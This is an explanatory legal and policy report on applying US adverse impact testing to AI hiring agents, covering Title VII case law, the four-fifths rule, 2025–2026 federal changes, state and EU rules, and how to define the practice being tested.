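# Applying adverse impact testing to general-purpose AI agents that make hiring decisions

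## How adverse impact law works and how hiring agents differ from scoring models

Adverse impact testing compares how often a hiring procedure selects people of different races, sexes or other legally protected groups. It is meant to find procedures that look neutral but screen out one group much more than another. The US rules for it date from the 1970s and were designed for written tests and job requirements. Auditors later applied the same methods to scoring software. Some employers have now begun to use hiring agents to evaluate candidates. These agents are built on general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, and they search for, screen, question and rank candidates based on open-ended instructions.

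Suppose an employer has 400 applications for a warehouse supervisor's job, 250 from men and 150 from women. A recruiter gives an agent the applications and the job advertisement and asks it to choose ten people worth interviewing. The agent returns seven men and three women, with a paragraph on each. Neither the recruiter's instructions nor the paragraphs mention sex. The first legal question is whether choosing seven men and three women counts as a disparity at all. If it does, whether the employer has a legal problem depends on which criteria the agent used, whether those criteria matter for the job, and whether another way of choosing would have worked as well.

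### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (42 U.S.C. *§ 2000e–2*), which bars employers from refusing to hire anyone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. An employer telling a hiring agent to prefer men would be a clear example. The protected trait need not be the only reason for the decision. Since 1991, a plaintiff has only had to show that it was a motivating factor.

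Disparate impact, which personnel specialists usually call adverse impact, is a markedly lower selection rate for one protected group under a procedure that is neutral on its face, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court read this idea into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, on 8 March 1971. *U.S. Supreme Court Bans Discrimination in Hiring* (Yearley, 2023) identifies the lead plaintiff as Willie Griggs, a Black worker at the company's Dan River Steam Station. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a standardised intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the job well, and both fell more heavily on Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII reached practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". These facts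 come from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine and therefore unlikely to overstate the case.

In 1989 the Supreme Court made adverse impact claims harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where the cannery workers were mostly non-white and the other workers mostly white. The Court held that these raw statistics were not enough. The plaintiffs had to isolate the specific practice that caused the disparity and persuade the court that the employer's justification failed. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress overrode the rule on justification but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

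A claim now runs in three steps. In the warehouse case, a rejected woman would first have to show that a particular employment practice caused the disparity. When an agent does several things at once, it is hard to say what counts as one practice. The employer would then have to prove business necessity, meaning that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with the needs of the business. If the employer did so, the woman could still win by showing that it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that would serve the employer equally well with less adverse impact. So a low selection rate does not by itself make an employer liable, but it can require the employer to justify the practice that caused it.

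The employer also may not swap a few names to improve the figures. Title VII forbids adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the exam would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer with a bad ratio has to look at the procedure, and needs good evidence before changing it because of the ratio.

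### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The first of the three steps requires a number, which usually comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, adopted the guidelines with three other federal agencies in 1978. They have not been rescinded, although the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's approach in them is unconstitutional.

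A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer hires or moves to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, the rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and

impact ratio = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, set out in the EEOC's *§ 1607.4* (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in this example has a ratio below 0.8 and would have had to select 48 of the Black applicants to reach it.

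The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and it can mislead in both directions. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines gives the example of a ban on applicants with arrest records, assuming that nationally it would disqualify 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic whites. The pass rates would be 90 and 96 per cent, a ratio of about 0.94, which is well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the national sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

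When few people are selected, one different choice can reverse the result. If a ten-person shortlist includes seven of 250 men and three of 150 women, the selection rates are 2.8 per cent for men and 2.0 per cent for women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.71. Replacing one man with a woman lowers the men's rate to 2.4 per cent and raises the women's to 2.7 per cent, so women become the favoured group. In such cases, the EEOC considers enforcement generally inappropriate and looks for a pattern over a longer period. Testing whether the agent disadvantages women therefore requires many shortlists, and combining them makes sense only if the same procedure produced them all.

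### One application, two systems

One of the 400 applicants is a woman with nine years' experience in a distribution centre and a two-year gap in her résumé. How her application is handled depends a good deal on the kind of software that receives it.

The best-documented older system is that of pymetrics, a vendor that built fixed scoring models, which are trained for a hiring task and always give the same applicant data the same score. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on pymetrics records of about 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022. The models did not use employment history. Instead, applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning ability. Each employer's model was trained by comparing the game results of at least 50 of its current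 staff in the role with random profiles from the pymetrics database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, with those above 0.5 labelled "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend". About 42 per cent of applications were labelled "do not recommend", and employers probably never looked at them. Applicants' game results were reused for 330 days, so anyone who applied in that time for another job that used the same model would have received the same score.

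Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data to test, and against Asian applicants at 5.3 per cent, even though pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from every model it built. They could detect this because the models stayed unchanged long enough to be tested.

A hiring agent has no predetermined score for her. Its behaviour depends on its configuration, meaning the model version, instructions, tools, job description and settings under which it runs. In a typical run, the language model might read the advertisement and the recruiter's request and write its own description of a good supervisor, which may include criteria the recruiter never asked for, such as unbroken recent employment. It then reads the woman's résumé as prose, perhaps in a batch with twenty others, and writes a short note that credits her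 nine years of experience and flags the gap. If it has access to email, it may ask her about the gap and record her answer, or her failure to answer by the evening. Finally, it compares its notes and picks ten people. She may come eleventh because of who else applied. If the recruiter mentions halfway through that they would like someone who can start on Monday, the criteria change for everyone whose application comes after that remark, and possibly for those before it.

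The agent's work can also begin before anyone applies. A speaker quoted in *Talent Acquisition Is Being Reinvented for the AI Era*, an article from SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, said that AI could already source, match, screen and interview candidates. The article predicts that agents will start contacting candidates themselves. This forecast comes from an enthusiast, but it shows how much of the process a single tool might come to cover.

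### What the testing rules take for granted

Title VII applies to an employer's hiring decisions even when the selection process is unstructured. The Guidelines cover interviews and the review of application forms as well as written tests. Like human recruiters, and unlike an exam, an agent does not work from fixed criteria. But the methods for testing adverse impact work best on exam-like procedures, and they rest on five assumptions that may not hold for an agent.

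Adverse impact testing assumes that the hiring procedure is stable. Under the EEOC's rules, an employer with too few selections to judge may use figures from a longer period, or from other places that used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". That condition is easy to check for a pymetrics model. With an agent, the vendor may replace the underlying language model mid-year, and the recruiter may rewrite the instructions for every vacancy. A year's shortlists may then come from a dozen different procedures, and some of these may have disadvantaged women while others did not.

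The Guidelines also expect employers to administer and score a procedure "under standardized conditions", so that every applicant faces the same criteria. A scoring model does this automatically because it applies the same weights to everyone. An agent's criteria can change as it works through the applications. It may assess the 12th applicant against the job advertisement alone, and the 390th against the advertisement plus whatever stood out in its notes on the previous 389. Employers can reduce this drift, for instance by fixing the criteria in writing and running each application separately, but each such restriction gives up some of the flexibility they chose an agent for.

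Calculating selection rates also requires an output that can be counted, such as a yes or no, or a score with a cut-off. A shortlist of ten can be counted, but each person's result depends on who else applies, whereas a score below a fixed cut-off fails regardless of the other applicants. An agent may also influence hiring mainly through the order of the list or how warmly it describes each candidate, which a count of who made the shortlist would miss. Scoring models can raise a similar problem. Bommasani and colleagues mention that some pymetrics clients preferred three or five tiers to a plain recommendation. Under the EEOC's existing rules, evidence that is good enough to justify a pass mark may not be good enough to justify a ranking.

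Calculating a selection rate also requires a known pool of applicants, and the courts have built that pool into the legal test. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), cited in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, the Supreme Court asked whether tests selected people in "a racial pattern significantly different from that of the pool of applicants". The EEOC defines an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in being considered, and it no longer counts a person who withdraws voluntarily. Both parts of that definition are hard to apply to agents. An agent that searches professional networking sites may pass over thousands of people who never indicated an interest. An agent that sends follow-up questions will lose some applicants who do not reply, and it is not obvious whether they withdrew or the questions screened them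 out. An agent may also find ten strong candidates in the first 150 of 400 files and open no more. The other 250 applicants belong in the count, but the shortlist does not show that their applications went unread.

The last assumption is that someone can reproduce the results. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 past applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 of its models. For 939 of the applicants, they obtained the outcomes they would have received for jobs they never applied for. This was possible only because the models are deterministic. Language models usually generate text by sampling from probabilities, so a second run on the same 400 files can produce different notes and select a different ten applicants. An auditor who wants to know why the woman from the distribution centre wasn't selected last spring needs the employer to have kept the instructions, the model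 version and the intermediate notes. Even with those records, a rerun generates a new sample that may not match the original decision.

The impact ratio can still be calculated despite this last failure. If an agent advanced 42 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, the ratio is 0.70 whether or not anyone can reproduce those results. But the cause of the disparity becomes uncertain, as does how well the ratio predicts results for future applicants. An unknown applicant pool is a worse problem because the ratio can't be calculated without it.

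### How far employers use agents

The official US figures cover AI of every kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Census Bureau survey and found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but the response rate was only around 10 per cent. Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

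The most useful survey on hiring is SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026*, which surveyed human resources staff in December 2025. The HR function used AI in 39 per cent of their organisations, and 27 per cent of organisations used it in recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 workers, 60 per cent used AI somewhere in HR. Much of this use was routine, such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews. SHRM drew the respondents from its own panel and did not weight the results to match employers at large. The report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Because it does not separate language models or agents from older software, 27 per cent is at best a rough upper limit on the share of surveyed employers using agents in recruiting.

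Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) puts the share of US employers using AI screening tools much higher, at 90 per cent. The underlying paper on pymetrics cites a version of that figure from a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture. Employers in 2021 were not using agents of the present kind.

Most claims about agents themselves come from companies with products or services to sell. *From Copilot to Autopilot* (2026), a report by the recruitment software vendor Atlas, says 38 per cent of agency recruiters are "actively using" agents or "agentic features", a phrase that could cover much ordinary automation. The consultancy Korn Ferry surveyed 1,600 talent leaders worldwide and found that 52 per cent planned to add autonomous agents to their teams in 2026, according to MarketingProfs' *Talent Acquisition Trends for 2026*. Another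 vendor, Avature, found that only 11 per cent of HR leaders had AI integrated into core HR processes and that more than half of organisations were still exploring or piloting it, according to Chain Store Age.

Two surveys from résumé companies are hard to reconcile on the point that matters most for adverse impact, which is whether software rejects people before anyone looks at them. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 51 per cent of employers used AI to flag "risky" applicants, such as those with career gaps, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) adds that 65 per cent of hiring managers had AI automatically rejecting applicants before human review. In the Resume Genius survey, nearly 80 per cent of hiring managers used AI, but only 6 per cent let it advance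 or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19 per cent had it screen some people out under rules that humans had set, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap. For example, a form that turns away anyone without a forklift licence rejects people automatically, but a hiring manager might or might not call it AI. In another survey, of more than 400 US recruiting leaders and practitioners, 69 per cent of companies reported using AI in some capacity, while 58 per cent of the leaders were not clear about the difference between AI and automation, according to Recruiting Headlines' *New Research Finds Candidates Are Outpacing Employers in AI Adoption*.

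## Which laws require testing, and whether they cover agents

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes the clearest legal duty in the United States to calculate impact ratios. It forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has calculated the software's impact ratios within the past year. Title VII makes employers liable for disparities they cannot justify but does not require them to test for any. Employers used to have a strong reason to test anyway, because the EEOC might investigate them and courts often relied on its Guidelines. Since 2025 the federal government has removed much of that reason, while several states have written their own rules.

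### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order stated that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups fare differently, and the Justice Department later quoted this in a press release.

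A month after the order, the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut off funding to state agencies that brought similar ones, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In June 2026 it announced a new national enforcement plan, under which it will stop investigating disparate-impact claims, according to Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*. A rejected applicant still has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but she can no longer count on the agency to obtain the employer's selection figures.

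The Justice Department had meanwhile ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money, in a rule that CBS News dates to December 2025. The department could do this by regulation because Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI. Congress did write it into Title VII in 1991, and no agency can repeal a statute, so the administration needed a new interpretation of Title VII's existing text.

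### The Justice Department opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded on 9 June 2026 that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC applied them. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked the Office about this in February.

The Office argues that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group more than others. If unequal results alone can make an employer liable, it reasons, the employer's safest course is to monitor its hiring results by race and change its practices until the results look acceptable. The Office considers this a decision based on race. The Constitution bars the government from making such decisions, and the Office believes it also bars the government from pressing private employers to make them. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded its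 firefighters' exam because it feared a disparate-impact suit.

The Office's argument then relies on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that basing liability on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Government lawyers are supposed to avoid a reading of a statute that raises constitutional doubts when another plausible reading does not. So the Office kept disparate impact in Title VII but changed its purpose to detecting discrimination that an employer probably intended. Under this reading, an employer whose practice has an innocent explanation is not liable, however large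 the disparity.

The Office made three corrections to the EEOC's approach, one for each step of a claim.

- **Business necessity.** The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job-related. Only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
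- **Causation.** The plaintiff must identify the specific practice in her complaint and allege facts showing that it, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices, caused the disparity. She must then prove this at every later stage.
- **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another available practice would have less adverse impact and serve the employer just as well, counting cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement stands.

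The agent marked down the warehouse applicant for a two-year gap in her résumé. A recruiter can explain in a sentence why steady employment is useful in a supervisor, and under the Office's reading that would probably be enough. She would find it harder to prove causation than someone who failed an exam, because she has never seen the agent's instructions and may not know that the gap counted against her. She might do slightly better on alternatives, since rewording an instruction costs almost nothing and the employer could not easily object to the expense. But few employers know how well their present wording picks supervisors, so the effectiveness of any other wording would be open to debate.

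The Office also criticized the Guidelines' rules on validation, the evidence that a selection procedure measures or predicts job performance. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third, and called the demands incomprehensible to a typical employer. It also objected to adverse impact testing itself. The Guidelines call for validation only where a procedure has adverse impact, but an employer often cannot know whether it does without calculating the figures. The Office argued that the rules therefore bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice.

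Even on this view, selection rates still have some uses in federal law. The Office accepts statistics as one piece of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose. It expressly does not address age discrimination, for which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under a separate statute. It also maintains that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally, so a white or male applicant could rely on an agent's selection rates too.

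### Replies to the opinion, and its legal force

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that a group of former EEOC leaders and practitioners, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published on 1 July. They argue that the Office describes Title VII as a ban on acting from a forbidden motive, but since 1964 the statute has also barred practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, which describes an effect. They also object that the Office relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, whereas the majority worked out how Title VII's rules on motive and effect fit together. They consider *Callais* a poor guide because it dealt with the deliberate use of race in drawing congressional districts. And they say the Office produced no evidence that disparate-impact law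 pushes employers into race-based decisions.

The wording of the 1991 amendments supports the former officials on the burden of proof. The amendments require the employer to "demonstrate" business necessity, and they define that verb to include the burden of persuasion. Presuming that ordinary selection procedures are job-related comes close to moving the burden back to the applicant, where *Wards Cove* had put it before the amendments. The Office's demanding test for alternatives has a similar weakness, because it relies partly on *Wards Cove*, while the statute ties alternative practices to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided that case.

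*Inclusive Communities* gives the Office stronger support, because its warning about statistics comes from a majority opinion. But the same majority upheld disparate-impact claims and thought the doctrine's existing limits already kept it constitutional. How the current Court would rule is uncertain, though *Callais* gives employers some reason for optimism.

Until a court rules, the opinion guides only the EEOC and other executive agencies. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues against the administration that only Congress and the courts can change the law. Law firms that defend employers agree. Husch Blackwell tells clients that the opinion does not amend Title VII, override Supreme Court precedent or bind federal courts, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in future cases.

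State enforcement has not stopped either. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not eliminate disparate-impact claims under state law. New Jersey's civil rights division adopted detailed disparate-impact rules six months before the opinion. The federal government may still challenge such rules, since Executive Order 14281 directed the US Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides them.

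Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the DOJ opinion made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing. An employer that stops testing will learn of a disparity from a plaintiff's expert, while one that keeps testing, finds a disparity and rewrites the agent's instructions to improve the ratio risks being accused of acting because of race. Stopping seems to me the greater risk for an employer that changes criteria because they predict performance poorly and records that reason at the time.

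The former officials thought the opinion was especially risky where AI is involved, because it appears to let employers use screening tools that nobody has checked against the requirements of the job. Burrows (2026) argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. She wrote that until Congress legislates on AI, civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for these rejections.

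### The Uniform Guidelines and the EEO-1 reports

The EEOC has been withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. The interpretive part contains the four-fifths rule and the validation standards. In July, the agency scheduled the final repeal of this part for November 2026, effective January 2027, without public comment. The record-keeping part requires employers to keep validation documents and records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. The agency planned only to propose withdrawing this part, with a comment period to follow.

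Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in the autumn that the interpretive repeal had since gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have followed by early December, so the Guidelines would remain in force for now.

The EEOC has not repealed the record-keeping duty, but the status of its White House approval is a little unclear. DirectEmployers (2026), an association that advises federal contractors, reported that a White House office had renewed the approval on 24 June, until June 2029. National Law Review mentions an approval that appeared on a government website in June and that officials corrected within days. It does not identify the approval, but it may be the same one.

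The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal hiring, has already removed the Guidelines from its regulations through an interim final rule and gave the public 60 days to comment. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July and changes little for private employers. Federal agencies must still use selection procedures that are job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. A federal office that lets an agent rank applicants must therefore still connect the agent's criteria to the job, though OPM's regulations no longer refer to the Guidelines' method of doing so.

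Repealing the Guidelines would leave private employers' liability unchanged. They would still have to prove business necessity, but would no longer have an officially approved way to do it. National Law Review considers it an open question whether judges will go on using the old validation principles as persuasive guidance. I expect many will, since those principles rest on decades of personnel research and on Supreme Court decisions, and nobody has proposed a replacement. The four-fifths rule is more vulnerable because it appears nowhere in Title VII. After repeal it would survive as a convention among courts, statisticians and auditors.

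The EEO-1 reports ended more quickly. From 1966, large private employers told the EEOC each year how many people they employed in each job category, by race, ethnicity and sex. The figures covered employees but not applicants, so nobody could use them to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio. Investigators used them to decide which employers to examine more closely.

The EEOC (2026) argued in its July proposal that the reports make employers classify staff by race without any allegation of wrongdoing, and may encourage them to discriminate against people not considered minorities. It also cited the reporting burden, which one of its earlier notices had put at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year. On 8 December the commissioners voted 2–1 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Lucas has argued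 that the agency can still subpoena such data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and would make it harder to prove. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, objected that without the reports, staff will take longer to work out which employers to investigate.

The vote also creates a small problem in New York. Local Law 144 defines the groups that an auditor must compare by reference to the categories employers report on the EEO-1 form, and it cites the federal regulation behind the form. The city can probably treat the reference as fixed to the old form, but writing the categories into its own rules would be safer.

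### What states, cities and the European Union demand

Few of the rules outside federal law require an employer to calculate anything. Most either forbid discriminatory results or ask for notice and paperwork.

| Law | In force | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly impact ratios from an independent auditor, a public summary, and notice to candidates |
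| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Non-discrimination, and records kept for four years |
| California privacy regulations | January 2026; notice and opt-out duties from January 2027 | A risk assessment, notice, and in some cases a right to opt out |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | Non-discrimination and notice |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | December 2025 | Non-discrimination |
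| EU AI Act, hiring systems | December 2027 | Risk management, human oversight and notice |

California's civil rights regulations do not require bias testing, but they come closest to rewarding it. If an applicant sues over an automated system, the court may consider whether the employer tested it for bias, how good and how recent the test was, what it covered, what it found and what the employer did about the results. The court may also consider the absence of a test. For an agent, the test's recency and scope matter most. For example, a January audit provides little evidence about how an agent behaves after its vendor replaces the language model in June.

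The state's privacy regulations come from a different agency and apply only to larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data. Their opt-out right has an exception for hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the exception would be wise to have figures to support it.

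Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI that "has the effect" of subjecting people to discrimination in recruitment, hiring or promotion, even if the discrimination is unintentional. The amendment also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must give notice that they use AI this way, but the clause mentions notice to an "employee", so it is unclear whether outside applicants must be notified. New Jersey's rules explain how disparate-impact claims work under the state's existing discrimination law and confirm that it covers automated tools.

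Colorado and Connecticut passed laws in this field in 2026. Colorado's SB 26-189 replaced the state's AI Act of 2024, which would have required employers to assess high-risk systems every year for algorithmic discrimination. Compliance guides written for the 2024 act are now out of date.

The EU AI Act classes systems intended for recruitment as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent staff to that oversight, keep the logs, and tell its workers' representatives and applicants that it uses the system. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027. The Act does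 not set a threshold like the four-fifths rule or require a company to publish selection rates by group. A provider would find it hard to examine its system for bias without comparing groups in some way, but it may choose which comparison to use.

### Two cases: a recruiting agent and a general assistant

Legislators wrote many of these definitions with scoring software in mind. Two hypothetical employers, each hiring a warehouse supervisor, help show how far the definitions reach. The first buys a recruiting product, sold as an agent, that reads all 400 applications and returns a ranked shortlist. At the second, a manager with a subscription to a general-purpose assistant uploads the résumés and asks for the ten best.

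Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", which are computational processes, derived from machine learning or similar techniques, that issue a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. A tool qualifies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules count rankings and résumé tags as simplified output, but not interview transcripts. Both employers receive a list of ten names, which is a recommendation or a ranking regardless of any accompanying text.

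A defence lawyer could still argue that a language model is not the kind of technology the law covers. The city's rules describe techniques in which a computer chooses the inputs and their weights to make a prediction or classification more accurate. That wording fits a fixed scoring model better than a language model, which its developers trained to predict text, not to classify supervisors. I doubt the argument would succeed, because the statute itself names artificial intelligence without qualification.

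Under the city's rules, an output substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore applies if the first employer interviews exactly the ten people on the list, but not if its recruiter reads all 400 applications and treats the agent's ranking as one of several equally weighted considerations. In that case, the law doesn't require an audit of the agent. The same test applies to the second employer. The definition doesn't require the vendor to have sold the software for hiring, so a manager who simply follows the assistant's list has probably used a covered tool. If so, she has broken the law, because no one has audited the assistant for this purpose and she didn't give the candidates the required ten business days' notice.

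Much of an agent's work can fall outside the city's definition, because the rules count only people who have applied for a specific position as candidates. An agent that searches professional profiles and decides whom to invite is not yet screening candidates in this sense, even if its choices largely determine what happens afterwards.

California and Illinois law cover general-purpose agents more clearly. California's civil rights regulations cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one. They exclude word processors, spreadsheets and calculators, unless these make the decision themselves. Illinois defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or content, and explicitly includes generative AI. Both definitions cover recruiting products and general-purpose assistants, regardless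 of how closely a manager follows their recommendations. Both states also cover smaller employers than Title VII does. California's employment discrimination law generally applies from five employees and Illinois's from one, compared with 15 for Title VII.

The difficulty with the general assistant in these states is that the employer may not know anyone used it. If a manager uses it without telling HR, the employer cannot give notice of it, and the employer cannot keep four years of records that are in the manager's personal account. The recruiting product at least comes with a contract and a vendor. California's regulations also use "agent" in its older legal sense, meaning a person or company acting on the employer's behalf. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer may count as an agent and share the employer's liability.

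Title VII and New Jersey law cover an employer's hiring practices regardless of the type of software used. A manager who asks an AI assistant for ten names has adopted a practice, just as if she had asked a colleague.

Of these laws, the EU Act distinguishes most sharply between recruiting agents and general assistants, because it classifies a system by its intended purpose. A company that sells a recruiting agent has built a high-risk system and must meet the full set of duties. The maker of a general assistant did not intend it for such a specific use. But anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that builds a résumé-sorting service on top of an assistant for all its recruiters would seem to have done that. It is much less clear whether a manager does so by typing one request. If that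 counts, her employer must meet the same documentation and risk management requirements as a software company for an afternoon's work; otherwise, the least controlled use of AI in hiring has the fewest duties.

### What model makers permit

The companies that make the underlying models also set conditions on their use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. Google's generative AI prohibited use policy, revised in December 2024, bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in employment and similar fields unless a human supervises them. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 classifies résumé screening and hiring tools as high-risk uses. It requires a qualified professional to review the output and the user to disclose that AI was involved. These requirements apply only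 to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses, so much recruiting software might be exempt.

All of these policies let the manager ask for ten names without comparing selection rates. At most, they require a person to review the result. In New York, that review can also exempt the employer from Local Law 144 if the reviewer gives the agent's ranking no more weight than her other criteria. An employer could then comply with the model maker's policy and not need an audit under the city's law, even if no one had checked whether the agent passes over women.

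## Deciding what counts as the practice being tested

An employer that wants to check its hiring agent for adverse impact first has to decide which results to count together. It could pool everyone the agent screened in a year, take one manager's applicants at a time, or look separately at each step of the agent's work. This is a legal question as well as a statistical one, because Title VII requires a plaintiff to show that a "particular employment practice" caused the disparity. The employer then has to justify the practice she names, which could be an instruction to prefer unbroken employment or the choice of language model. If it is the instruction, a less discriminatory alternative might be a different wording.

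### How the Supreme Court has treated practices

Most of the doctrine comes from four Supreme Court cases, none of which involved software. The earliest began in 1978, when Connecticut gave a written exam to 329 candidates for permanent posts as welfare supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54 per cent), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80 per cent), an impact ratio of 0.68. Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. Shortly before the trial, the state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates, or 22.9 per cent of the original Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of the white ones.

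In *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982), the state argued that its final promotion results were a complete defence against the claims of four Black candidates whom its exam had shut out. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did nothing for those four. An employer whose agent rejects too many women at the résumé stage therefore cannot use a recruiter's later rebalancing as a defence. The Connecticut exam was a barrier that people passed or failed, and an agent that rejects everyone without a forklift licence creates the same kind of barrier. A note the agent makes about a candidate's employment gap is harder to classify, because nobody fails at that point.

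Until 1988, all the U.S. Supreme Court's disparate-impact cases concerned tests or fixed requirements, such as a minimum height. *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) was brought by Clara Watson, a Black teller at a Texas bank with about 80 employees, who had lost four promotions to white colleagues. The bank had no formal criteria and let its supervisors choose whom to promote. All eight justices who took part agreed that employees may bring disparate-impact claims against subjective judgement. Their main concern was that employers could otherwise evade liability. If subjective systems were exempt, Duke Power could have kept its diploma and test requirements and escaped liability by adding a short interview, because the system as a whole would then have counted as subjective.

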